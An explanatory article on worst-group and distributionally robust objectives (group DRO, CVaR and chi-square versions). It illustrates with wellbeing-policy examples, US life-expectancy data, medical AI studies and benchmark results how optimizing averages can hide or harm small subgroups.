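# Worst-Group and Distributionally Robust Objectives as Safeguards for Hidden Subgroups

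## How can a rising average hide a group that is doing worse?

Worst-group and distributionally robust objectives are rules for choosing a model or policy by its results for the people it serves worst. They come from statistics and machine learning, where people usually choose by the average result. A system with a good average can still fail a small share of its users. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a speech recognizer that is highly accurate overall but makes many more mistakes on minority accents. Governments that track life satisfaction also rely heavily on averages, so they can have the same problem.

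### Averages of error and averages of wellbeing

In machine learning, loss is the penalty for one prediction or decision. It might be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, or the squared difference between a predicted number and the true one. Risk is the expected loss over a population, or over one group within it. Developers have only a sample of the population, so they cannot compute its risk exactly. Instead, they normally pick the model with the lowest average loss on their training data. This is called empirical risk minimization (ERM), or average-loss training.

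A wellbeing indicator is a measure used to represent how well people's lives are going, such as reported life satisfaction, income or an index of household assets. The OECD's *Guidelines on Measuring Subjective Well-being* (2025) recommends measuring life satisfaction on a scale from 0 (not at all satisfied) to 10 (completely satisfied). By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries collected life-satisfaction data in nationally representative household surveys. Averaging works the same way for wellbeing scores as for losses, although higher scores are better and higher losses are worse.

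Divide a population into K groups that do not overlap and together include everyone. Write p for a group's share of the population and m for its average score. Then

$$\text{population average} = p_1 m_1 + p_2 m_2 + \dots + p_K m_K$$

Each group affects the average in proportion to its size. If 5% of people lose a full point and no one else's score changes, the average falls by 0.05. Overall risk is also an average weighted by group size, so it can be low even when a small group's risk is high. Hashimoto and colleagues call this "representation disparity".

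Suppose 95% of people belong to a majority with an average life satisfaction of 7.0, and 5% to a minority with an average of 5.0. A government can choose between two policies.

| | Majority (95%) | Minority (5%) | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7.0 | 5.0 | 6.90 |
| Policy A | 7.2 | 4.0 | 7.04 |
| Policy B | 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.95 |

A planner who goes by the average picks A, under which the minority loses one point. Under a worst-group objective, the planner judges each policy by its result for the group that fares worst, and so picks B, where that result is 6.0 rather than 4.0.

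A gain of only about 0.053 points for the majority cancels a one-point loss for the minority in the average. If the minority were 1% of the population, a gain of about 0.01 points would be enough. The minority's score under A could also be much lower without changing the ranking. It would have to drop below 2.2 for B to have a higher average than A, and below 1.2 for doing nothing to have a higher average than A.

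A can still be defended. Out of every 1,000 people, 950 belong to the group that gains under A, and A adds 140 points in total, compared with 50 under B. Someone who thinks a point of life satisfaction matters equally whoever gets it has a reason to choose A. The worry is that a planner who sees only the averages, 7.04 and 6.95, might choose A as the slightly better option without ever deciding that the minority's loss is worth it.

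American life expectancy rose from 76.8 years in 2000 to 79.1 in 2019, according to the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington. *Ten Americas* (Dwyer-Lindgren, Baumann and colleagues, 2024) divides the population into ten groups by race and ethnicity combined with factors such as place, income and segregation. Life expectancy rose in most of these groups, but it fell from 72.3 years to 70.2 for American Indian and Alaska Native people in fourteen inland states, mostly western. Both levels are uncertain by more than a year, partly because death certificates sometimes record race wrongly, but the estimated fall of 2.1 years has a much narrower range, from 1.6 to 2.6. This group made up 0.40% of the population in 2021, so its fall lowered national life expectancy by roughly three days. That estimate is approximate because national life expectancy is not exactly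 a weighted sum of the groups' figures.

Separate figures for American Indian and Alaska Native people as a whole would not have revealed the fall either. Mokdad, Dwyer-Lindgren and Murray (2026) report in *Chronic Disease and Disability in the United States* that this population had no net gain between 2000 and 2019. That was bad news when other groups gained, but it could still hide a two-year decline among nearly half of the population. The decline is visible only when researchers break the figures down by both race and place.

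One partial fix is to publish the share of people who score below a very low threshold alongside the mean. The OECD recommends this where possible, and the World Wellbeing Movement's *UK Wellbeing Report 2026* also stresses looking at both. But the share doesn't show who is below the threshold. If as many people in the majority rise above it as people in the minority fall below it, the share does not change.

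### Choosing by the average

Maximizing an average is riskier than reporting it, because maximizing it can cause a group's decline as well as hide it. Average American life expectancy only hid a decline that had other causes, since nobody set policy by choosing whatever would raise that average most.

Choosing a plan because it has the highest average can hurt a minority in a way that merely reporting the average does not. If a government settles on a plan for other reasons and then publishes the average, the average played no part in what the minority gained or lost. But an analyst or a program might compare thousands of plans and keep the one with the highest average. Some of those plans may take a point from each member of a 5% minority and give 0.06 points to everyone else, and any such plan has a higher average than the status quo. A wider search is more likely to find such trades, and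 the objective gives no reason to reject them. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which two types of people make up 99% and 1% of an algorithm's users and want completely different things. Maximizing total welfare then aligns the algorithm fully with the majority and hurts the minority.

Training a model to minimize average loss can leave a minority group with a high loss. *Machine learning*, the notes from Stanford's AI course CS221, gives a small example in which the model is a straight line through the origin and only its slope can change. Two data points from a minority lie on a line of slope 4, and four from a majority lie on a line of slope 1, so no single slope fits both groups. At a slope of 1, the average squared error is 7.5, but the minority's is 22.5 and the majority's is 0. Minimizing the average moves the slope only to 1.09,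 which leaves the minority's loss above 20 and the majority's under 1. Minimizing the larger of the two group losses instead moves the slope to 1.58. This lowers the minority's loss to about 15, but it raises the majority's to about the same level and roughly doubles the average loss.

*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) uses a formula from economics in which social welfare is the average of each person's benefit multiplied by a weight that a social planner sets. Plain accuracy is the special case in which everyone has the same weight. On this view, a developer who maximizes accuracy has taken a position on how to distribute value, whether or not they thought about it.

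A better indicator would not settle the choice between policies A and B. Both are already judged by life satisfaction, so the choice depends entirely on how one person's score is combined with another's. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) warns that AI systems scale up whatever objective people build into them, so small errors in the objective can produce large distortions. It proposes measures of human flourishing in place of narrow targets such as engagement or revenue. That is a reasonable proposal for what to measure, but it leaves open how to combine people's scores.

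Public officials have some protection against the mistake. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), which covers British government proposals, measures wellbeing in WELLBYs. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year, worth £13,000 in 2019 prices. Gains and losses of the same size count equally. For 1,000 people, policy A would be worth £1.82 million a year and policy B £650,000. But the guidance also tells analysts to look beyond averages and work out who will be worst affected. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its main rulebook for appraising spending proposals, tells officials to rank options by social value but forbids them to decide on that ranking alone. They must also consider, where relevant, how costs and benefits fall on different groups and places. An official who followed these rules ought to notice the problem with A, provided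 somebody knew there was a minority to look for. A program that maximizes the total doesn't check how each group fares unless its designer adds that step.

Maximizing an average can sometimes help small or badly-off groups. HM Treasury cites evidence that people with lower wellbeing gain more from cultural activities and from time in green spaces. Where that holds, a planner who maximizes total wellbeing has a reason to direct these activities and spaces to people with lower wellbeing. But without separate figures for each group, the planner can't tell this situation from the one in the table.

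### Three ways of being hidden

The planner in the example knew who belonged to the minority, but often nobody does. The reason nobody knows affects what anyone can do about it.

A group is hidden in the strict sense when its members are in the data and are badly served in the same way, but no label identifies them. Medicine has well-documented cases. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019) looked for unrecognized subsets of cases in medical image data and found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. Larger subsets had dominated the overall scores.

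The gap can be much wider than that, depending on the measure. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports one subgroup, men with a high body mass index, for whom the system's accuracy was 89% but its sensitivity was only about 10%, so it missed roughly nine in ten of those who had the condition. Even a separate accuracy score for these men would have hidden the failure, because accuracy averages over sick and healthy patients, and few of these men were sick. The two figures, together with the system's 95% success rate on healthy men, imply that only about 7% of the subgroup had the condition.

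Official statistics have unlabelled groups too. American death records from before 2011 do not fully separate Asian people from Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, whose health outcomes are clearly different. Dwyer-Lindgren and colleagues had to define one of their ten groups to work around this limitation.

In other cases the group is labeled, but the survey includes too few of its members. The OECD advises at least 2,000 respondents for a wellbeing survey, and ideally 5,000 or more. A representative sample of 2,000 would include about 100 people from a group with a 5% share of the population, and about eight from a group with a 0.4% share. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 2 points, a one-point fall between two such surveys would stand out from sampling noise in the group of 100 but not in the group of eight. Statistical agencies often respond by leaving the figure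 out. The National Congress of American Indians (NCAI), in *Data Disaggregation*, uses the phrase "Asterisk Nation" for American Indians and Alaska Natives because data displays so often have an asterisk in place of their number. Dividing the population into finer categories can uncover more disparities, but it also shrinks the groups, until the estimates are too noisy to use.

Some people are not in the data. NCAI also complains that some federal and state agencies leave American Indians and Alaska Natives out of data collection altogether. The OECD's current recommendations cover adults and older adolescents, with guidance on children still to come. They also rule out proxy answers, in which one household member responds for another. There are good reasons for that rule, but it means that someone who cannot answer for themselves has no score. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that no algorithm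 can control the worst-case risk for a group with almost no chance of appearing in the sample.

When the data includes group labels, developers can train a model to minimize the loss of the worst-off group. Without labels, they can train it to perform well under the worst plausible reweighting of the people in the data, which is the idea behind distributionally robust optimization (DRO). Neither method can help people who are missing from the data.

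Remedies built for prediction error may not work for wellbeing. A developer can usually check a prediction against a recorded answer, and can compute the loss of every candidate model on every person in the data. A planner can't make the same comparison between policies A and B, because each person lives under only one of them. The planner has to estimate what people would have reported under the other.

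## What does a worst-group objective do when the groups are known?

The usual way to train a model for the worst-off of several labeled groups is group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the version that later studies usually compare against. It uses group labels during training, but the trained model doesn't need them to make predictions.

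### Why the worst mixture is a single group

DRO picks the model that does best under the least favourable distribution in an uncertainty set. In group DRO, that set contains every population made up of the same K groups in any proportions. Write R for a group's risk under the model θ, and q for the share that each group has in the mixture. The shares add up to 1. Then

$$\min_\theta \max_q \; \left[ q_1 R_1(\theta) + \dots + q_K R_K(\theta) \right] = \min_\theta \max_k R_k(\theta)$$

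The two sides are equal because a mixture's risk is a weighted average of the group risks, and a weighted average can't be larger than the largest value being averaged. Suppose two groups have risks of 0.2 and 0.8. An even mixture has a risk of 0.5, and a mixture with 90% from the second group has a risk of 0.74. The risk peaks at 0.8, when everyone comes from the second group.

A group's size therefore does not affect the objective, so a group with 0.4% of the population counts as much as one with 95%. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) identifies this objective with the max-min criterion of the philosopher John Rawls. The worst group's risk is also an upper limit on the average risk. If no group's risk is above 0.3, the average stays at or below 0.3 however the groups' proportions change, as long as the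 people within each group stay the same.

### The training algorithm

A developer could find the worst group at each step and train on that group alone. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm along these lines was sometimes unstable. Theirs keeps a weight for each group and shifts the weights gradually:

1. Start with equal weights.
2. Take some training examples and compute each group's loss under the current model.
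3. Multiply each group's weight by the exponential of its loss times a step size η, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss, with each group counting in proportion to its weight. Then return to step 2.

Step 3 in symbols, with L for a group's current loss, is

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \, e^{\eta L_g}}{q_1 e^{\eta L_1} + \dots + q_K e^{\eta L_K}}$$

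With two equally weighted groups, losses of 0.2 and 0.8, and a step size of 1, the first group's weight becomes 0.5 × e^0.2, or about 0.61, and the second's becomes 0.5 × e^0.8, or about 1.11. After rescaling, the second group's weight is about 0.65, up from 0.50. If the losses never changed, it would reach 0.77 after two updates and more than 0.99 after ten. But training now gives the second group more weight, so its loss should fall. The weights stop changing once the two losses are equal.

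Training with a worst-group objective takes about as long as ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues put the difference at under 5%. They also prove that their algorithm approaches the best achievable worst-group loss if the loss is convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, so that training can't get stuck at a low point that isn't the lowest. Neural networks don't meet that condition, so the evidence that the algorithm works for them is experimental.

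For convex losses, training with some fixed set of group weights gives the same model as group DRO, but finding those weights means solving the group DRO problem first. In the straight-line example from Stanford's course, the sensible guess of equal weights moves the slope only to about 1.16, where the minority's loss is still about 20. To reach the worst-group solution of 1.58, the minority would need about 81% of the weight. For neural networks, suitable weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a small non-convex case in which group DRO reduces the worst-group loss to 0.6, while every fixed weighting leaves it at 1.0.

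### The 2019 experiments

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets, each with a cue that predicts the right answer for most training examples but fails for a small group.

- **Waterbirds** consists of photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear on water. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.
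- **CelebA** consists of photographs of celebrities, and the task is to say whether the person is blond. Few of the men are, and blond men make up 1,387 of 162,770 training images.
- **MultiNLI** consists of pairs of sentences. The task is to say whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. Only 1,521 of 206,175 training pairs have a negation in a second sentence that follows from the first.

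At first the method made little difference. Large neural networks can fit their training data perfectly, and these got at least 99% of the training examples right even in the worst group. When every group's training loss is close to zero, multiplying the group weights by the exponential of the loss barely changes them. A model with no training loss is already optimal under both objectives. The failures appeared only on new examples.

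Group DRO started to make a large difference when Sagawa and colleagues used regularization to stop the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. They applied either a penalty on large parameter values, set at 1,000 to 10,000 times its usual strength, or early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| | Average: average-loss training | Average: group DRO | Worst group: average-loss training | Worst group: group DRO |
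|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Default settings** | | | | |
| Waterbirds | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| CelebA | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| MultiNLI | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| **Strong penalty** | | | | |
| Waterbirds | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| CelebA | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| **Early stopping** | | | | |
| Waterbirds | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
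| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

The comparison under early stopping flatters group DRO. On Waterbirds it seems to raise worst-group accuracy by 79 points, from 6.7% to 86.0%. But early stopping had badly hurt average-loss training, which reached 60.0% under default settings. Against that baseline the gain is 26 points. (Group DRO itself gained 17 points on Waterbirds under default settings, so it wasn't quite useless there.)

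Sagawa and colleagues also compared the methods more fairly by tuning the penalty and stopping point separately for each. The worst-group objective raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

Some of these results include an adjustment for group size. A model tends to memorize the examples of a small group, so its training loss there is too optimistic. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images for the smallest group, and only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a term to each group's training loss before looking for the worst group:

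$$\text{adjusted loss of group } g = L_g + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

Here n is the number of training examples in the group, and C is a constant that the developer tunes. The best value for Waterbirds was 2, which adds about 0.27 to the loss of the group with 56 images and 0.03 to that of the largest group, with 3,498. This setting raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. At C = 4 the adjustment was too large, helping small groups but hurting large ones.

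### Simpler methods that do nearly as well

Later work found that methods that need much less compute come close to group DRO. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) randomly discarded examples until every group was as small as the smallest, then trained on average loss. On Waterbirds, this leaves 224 of 4,795 images. Worst-group accuracy was 89.1%, against 87.1% for group DRO in the same study, a difference within the margin of error.

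In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on average loss, then replaced only its final layer, fitting the new one on a small dataset with equal numbers from each group. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, and the final layer decides how much each feature counts. They suspected that ordinary training learns the right features but gives them too little weight. To check, they tested an ordinary network on Waterbirds images with the background replaced by plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. Even a network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background reached 94%.

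The table compares worst-group accuracy, in percent. The fourth dataset, CivilComments, is for classifying online comments as toxic or not, and its groups depend on whether the comment mentions identities such as religion or race.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training (Idrissi and colleagues) | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Equal-sized groups (Idrissi and colleagues) | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
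| Group DRO (Idrissi and colleagues) | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |
| Last-layer retraining (Kirichenko and colleagues) | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

Among the methods that Idrissi and colleagues ran with group labels, group DRO was clearly ahead only on MultiNLI. The first row, for average-loss training, may matter more. With careful tuning, this method reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% in the fairer comparison of 2019 and 74.9% in the study by Kirichenko and colleagues. Much of the gain that a paper attributes to group DRO seems to depend on how thoroughly the baseline was tuned.

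That tuning relied on group labels too. Idrissi and colleagues chose each model's settings by its worst-group accuracy on a labeled validation set held back from training. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy, averaged over the four datasets, fell by about 15 points for group DRO and about 16 for average-loss training. Even methods that guess the groups during training needed a labeled validation set to do well. In practice, that set may contain very few people from the group at risk. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, tested group DRO, last-layer retraining and other corrections with scarce data and few minority examples, and found that these conditions made model selection unreliable.

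Recent comparisons have not produced a clear winner. *SAGE* (2026) lists last-layer retraining at 92.9% on Waterbirds and group DRO at 89.9%, but the first figure is identical to the 2022 figure and was probably copied from it. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026) say in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* that the standard methods now perform similarly when only the proportions of the groups change. They made the test harder by also changing the people within a group. In their version of CelebA, none of the blond men wear glasses in the training data and all of them do in the test data. Worst-group accuracy was 59.2% for group DRO and 65.5% for last-layer retraining, far below the usual scores of nearly 90%, so the group label gave much less protection to blond men who differed from those in the training data. Group DRO did better on a dataset of colored digits and worse on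 CivilComments, although the margins of error were wide.

Most of these results come from image and text models that are small by current standards. *STaR-DRO* (2026) reports that standard group DRO gave a 70-billion-parameter language model a lower loss than ordinary fine-tuning did. But the groups appear to be annotation categories, so the result provides little evidence about groups of people.

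### Patient records

Health records are a better guide than pasted bird photos to what might happen with data on people's wellbeing. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used records of 212,140 patients admitted to Stanford's hospitals and two smaller databases from intensive care units. Their models predicted death in hospital, and for the Stanford patients also long stays and readmission within 30 days. They grouped patients by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity. They compared average-loss training on all patients with separate models for each group, balanced sampling, choosing models by their worst-group results, and five versions of group DRO.

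With few exceptions, no method, including robust training, beat ordinary training for each patient group. For predicting deaths at Stanford, the only improvement from group DRO was slightly better calibration for patients aged 75 to 90, meaning that their predicted risks were closer to the actual death rates. When the groups were age bands, group DRO made predictions worse for younger patients. Balanced sampling improved calibration for Black patients, and choosing models by their worst-group results slightly improved the ranking of women by risk, but neither method helped consistently across groups.

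Small group sizes limited what this study could detect. The Stanford data included about 160 deaths among Black patients, of which roughly 40 would fall in the quarter set aside for testing. Pfohl and colleagues put American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients in an "Other" category because there were so few of them, so the study doesn't show how any of these groups fared.

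A second, much larger study, *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022), used insurance claims from 5.8 million Americans to predict heart attacks and strokes over ten years. Doctors use such predictions to decide who should take statins, which lower cholesterol. Group DRO did not improve the ranking of patients by risk for any group, and usually made it substantially worse. One version improved calibration for some groups. The study also estimated the net benefit of prescribing statins based on each model's predictions, which is the reduction in heart attacks and strokes minus an allowance for the harms of treatment. Once the treatment threshold was corrected for calibration errors, no method gave any group a greater net benefit than ordinary training.

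The benchmark and hospital results probably differ because researchers chose the benchmarks for their misleading cues. In Waterbirds, looking at the bird works for every group, but ordinary training misses this rule because a shortcut works for most images. Group DRO can push the network toward the better rule. Nobody had identified a comparable shortcut in the patient records. The Stanford models also had age, sex and race among their inputs, so ordinary training could already adjust its predictions for each group. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that helping a group may require more data on its members or more informative measurements.

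Group DRO can also focus on a group that has little room to improve. Suppose one group has a loss of 0.6 that no model could bring below 0.55, while another has a loss of 0.5 that a better model could cut to 0.2. Group DRO focuses on the first group, even though its loss can fall by at most 0.05. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, describe this problem in medicine, where some patients have had fewer informative tests than others. They instead minimize the largest regret, the gap between a group's loss and the lowest loss achievable for that group. This requires estimating the lowest achievable loss, and the estimate was unreliable for their smallest hospital. When they restricted the models to measurements that all patients shared, plain group DRO helped a little, raising worst-group accuracy from 65.0% to 66.5% in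 an American health survey and from 64.4% to 65.9% in data from four cardiology hospitals.

Standard methods for protecting privacy during training cap the influence of each person's data and add random noise. The cap can cancel the extra weight that group DRO gives to people in a small group. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues address this by sampling more often from groups with high losses and adjusting the cap for each group. Their method achieved higher worst-group accuracy than earlier private methods without lowering average accuracy.

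### When the list of groups is incomplete

Group DRO protects the groups it is given, but it can hurt a group that is left out. Suppose a population has three groups, only the first two of which are labeled, and there are two candidate models. The first model has losses of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3 on the three groups, and the second has losses of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. Group DRO selects the second model because its worst loss on the labeled groups is 0.5 rather than 0.8, but the unlabeled group's loss is then three times as high as under the first model. If all three groups were labeled, group DRO would select the first model. Average-loss training would also select the first model if the groups made up 60%, 30% and 10% of the population.

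*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves a general version of this. For some omitted group, either the incomplete objective offers no improvement over average-loss training, or at least one of its solutions leaves that group worse off. The result doesn't mean that every omitted group suffers. Experiments by Sagawa and colleagues suggest that group DRO can still work well when the labels only roughly match the groups that matter. But without a label for a group, a developer cannot check which of these cases applies to that group.

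## Can an objective protect groups that nobody has labelled?

An objective can protect an unlabeled group if the developer specifies how small the group might be. Suppose a service has 1,000 users, including a hidden group of 50. The average loss of any 50 users can't be higher than the average loss of the 50 users with the highest losses. If the developer reduces that worst-case average to 0.3, the hidden group's average loss is at most 0.3, whoever its members are.

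Larger groups get the same protection. The average loss of the worst-off 80 users can't be higher than that of the worst-off 50, because the added users have losses no higher than those already counted, and no other group of 80 can have a higher average. A group of 30 isn't protected in this way, because its members could be the 30 worst-off users, whose average loss may be well above 0.3.

### Why the worst-off share covers every large enough group

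The smallest protected share, α, is the smallest fraction of the population the designer wants to cover. In the example it is 50 out of 1,000, or 0.05. The worst-off-share average is the average loss among the worst-off fraction α, which statisticians usually call conditional value at risk (CVaR). Conventions for α differ. *PERO* (2026), a paper on classifying encrypted internet traffic, uses α = 0.9 for the worst tenth, which would be α = 0.1 here.

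The guarantee is a case of DRO. To turn the whole population into one of its groups, give every member of the group the same weight and everyone else a weight of zero. The weights have to average 1, so in a group with share p each member's weight is 1/p. If p is at least α, no weight is above 1/α. With α = 0.05, nobody can count for more than 20 times their usual weight. The uncertainty set contains every reweighting that stays within this limit. Write w for a person's weight, ℓ for their loss under the model θ, and E for the average over the population. Then

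$$\max_{0 \le w \le 1/\alpha,\; E[w]=1} E[w\,\ell(\theta)] = \text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta)$$

The two sides are equal because the most damaging reweighting gives the maximum weight of 20 to the people with the highest losses, and the total runs out once 5% of the population has it. Every group with a share of at least α corresponds to one of the reweightings in the set, so its risk can't exceed the maximum:

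$$R_k(\theta) \le \text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta)$$

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove this inequality in *DORO*. The inequality requires no list of groups, and the groups may overlap. Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* that such a guarantee covers even groups defined only after the model is in use.

### A threshold in place of labels

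A formula from portfolio optimization lets a developer compute CVaR without sorting everyone by loss:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \min_\eta \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, E\big[\max(\ell(\theta) - \eta,\, 0)\big] \right\}$$

Here η is a threshold. Suppose four of ten people have losses of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the other six have zero loss, and α is 0.2. The worst-off two people have an average loss of 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, their losses exceed it by 0.3 and 0.1. The average excess over all ten people is 0.04, dividing by α gives 0.2, and adding the threshold gives 0.7. A threshold of 0.2 or 0.8 gives 0.8, which is too high. The best threshold separates the worst-off share from everyone else.

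The developer can optimize the threshold and the model together. If the loss is convex, this is a single convex problem (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020, *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*).

Higher wellbeing scores are better, so the planner maximizes the average score of the worst-off share, meaning the lowest-scoring fraction of people. In the earlier example, policy A gave the majority an average life satisfaction of 7.2 and the 5% minority 4.0, while policy B gave them 7.0 and 6.0. If everyone scores exactly their group's average, the worst-off 5% average 4.0 under A and 6.0 under B, so the planner would choose B with or without group labels.

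People on the better side of the threshold have no effect on the objective. Suppose a third policy leaves the minority at 6.0 but lowers the majority from 7.0 to 6.1. The worst-off 5% still average 6.0, so the objective treats this policy as equal to B, although 95% of people are worse off and nobody is better off. Martinez, Bertran and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness*, avoid such needless harm by keeping a small weight on everyone. Papadaki and colleagues do it by mixing in the plain average:

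$$(1-\epsilon)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha + \epsilon \times \text{average}$$

With ε = 0.1, policy B scores 6.10 and the wasteful policy 6.01. At ε = 1 the objective is the plain average again.

### Choosing the smallest protected share

A smaller α covers more groups but leaves less data to learn from. If α is 0.05, a training step on 100 records updates the model using only the five with the highest losses. In *Alpha and Prejudice*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) blame this shortage for the weak results of plain CVaR in their experiments. They also note that a record with a high loss isn't always useful, since a small change to the model may not reduce that loss.

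Martinez and colleagues prove that protection becomes useless below a critical group size. For a yes-or-no prediction with either of two standard losses, the critical share is twice the lowest achievable error rate, so the limit is serious when outcomes are hard to predict. If even the best possible model would be wrong about 2.5% of people, then setting α at 5% or less leads to a model that gives everyone a 50% chance of each answer. This happens because one possible group consists of everyone with the less likely answer for people like them, plus an equal number of similar people with the likely answer. The model can't tell the two kinds apart, so it can't do better than a coin flip for that group. Restricting the developer to simpler models doesn't avoid the problem if the coin-flip model is still allowed.

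A designer also needs some basis for choosing α. Li, Yao and colleagues suggest randomized response, which estimates a group's size without revealing who belongs to it. Each person flips a coin. On tails they answer truthfully, and on heads they flip again and answer "yes" or "no" at random. If a fraction β of the answers are "yes", the group's share is about 2β − 0.5, so 27.5% "yes" answers imply a share of 5%. With 2,000 respondents, that estimate would have a standard error of about two percentage points. The method helps when a group's members prefer not to have their membership recorded, but someone must already have thought of the group to ask about it.

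### The chi-square version

Hashimoto and colleagues, who wanted to stop badly served users from abandoning a service, used a different uncertainty set. CVaR limits the largest weight. Hashimoto and colleagues instead limit the average squared distance of the weights from 1, known as the chi-square divergence:

$$E\big[(w-1)^2\big] \le r$$

They prove that when the radius r is (1/α − 1)², no group with a share of at least α has a risk above the worst-case risk in this set. For α = 0.05, the radius is 19², or 361.

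A much smaller radius is enough. In a group with share α, a fraction α of the population has a weight of 1/α and everyone else has a weight of zero, so

$$E[w^2] = \alpha \times \frac{1}{\alpha^2} = \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

$$E\big[(w-1)^2\big] = E[w^2] - 2E[w] + 1 = \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1 = 19$$

Larger groups need a smaller radius. A radius of 361 is large enough to protect a group with a share of 1 in 362, or about 0.28%. A designer who uses this radius to protect groups with a 5% share therefore also protects groups about 18 times smaller.

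The extra protection weakens the guarantee for the groups the designer had in mind. If a model is wrong about 1% of people and each error has a loss of 1, a group that makes up 5% of people can have an error rate of at most 20%, which it reaches if it contains all the errors. CVaR gives exactly this limit. The chi-square limit is 44% with a radius of 19. With a radius of 361 it is 100%, which any model satisfies. Later work, including *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), kept the larger radius.

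The chi-square risk has a threshold form too:

$$\min_\eta \left\{ \eta + \sqrt{1+r}\,\sqrt{E\big[\max(\ell(\theta)-\eta,\,0)^2\big]} \right\}$$

(Hashimoto and colleagues print 2r where this formula has r; the 2r fits a divergence defined as half of theirs.) Because of the squared term, a person's weight grows in proportion to how far their loss exceeds the threshold, whereas CVaR gives everyone beyond the threshold the same weight. Hashimoto and colleagues preferred this version because it is easy to optimize and did better in their trials than the alternatives. Its guarantee is never tighter than CVaR's.

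### How loose the guarantee can be

Both versions protect a hidden group by protecting the worst-off individuals, who may not belong to it. Suppose there are 10,000 people under policies A and B, with 9,500 in the majority and 500 in the minority. Everyone in the minority still scores 4.0 under A and 6.0 under B, but 475 people in the majority (5% of it) now score 1 under both policies for unrelated reasons, such as chronic pain. The rest of the majority score above the minority, and the majority's average under each policy is the same as before.

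The worst-off 5% are now these 475 people and only 25 members of the minority. Their average scores are

$$\text{A: } \frac{475 \times 1 + 25 \times 4}{500} = 1.15 \qquad \text{B: } \frac{475 \times 1 + 25 \times 6}{500} = 1.25$$

The minority's two-point difference has shrunk to 0.10. The guarantee still holds, because the minority's average under A is no lower than 1.15, but it does little for people whose score could have been 6.0. If 500 or more people in the majority scored 1, the two policies would tie.

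A small gain elsewhere can now outweigh the minority's loss. Suppose policy C is the same as A except that better pain treatment raises the scores of the 475 people in pain from 1 to 1.2. The worst-off 5% then average 1.34, so the objective ranks C above B, although the minority scores 4.0 instead of 6.0. That choice is defensible, because the people in pain are worse off than anyone in the minority. But it means the objective protects the worst-off individuals, and protects the hidden group only to the extent that its members are among them.

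A larger α would help here. If the rest of the majority all have the same score, the worst-off 10% average about 2.7 under A and 3.7 under B, because that 10% includes all 500 members of the minority. But the formal guarantee would no longer cover a group with a 5% share.

Hashimoto and colleagues expect their limit to be tight when everyone in a group has the same loss. They expect it to be loose when α is small and a group with a low average loss contains a high-loss tail of about that size, as the majority does here. Mislabeled and unusual records can also fill the tail, and Zhai and colleagues found that they made these methods perform poorly.

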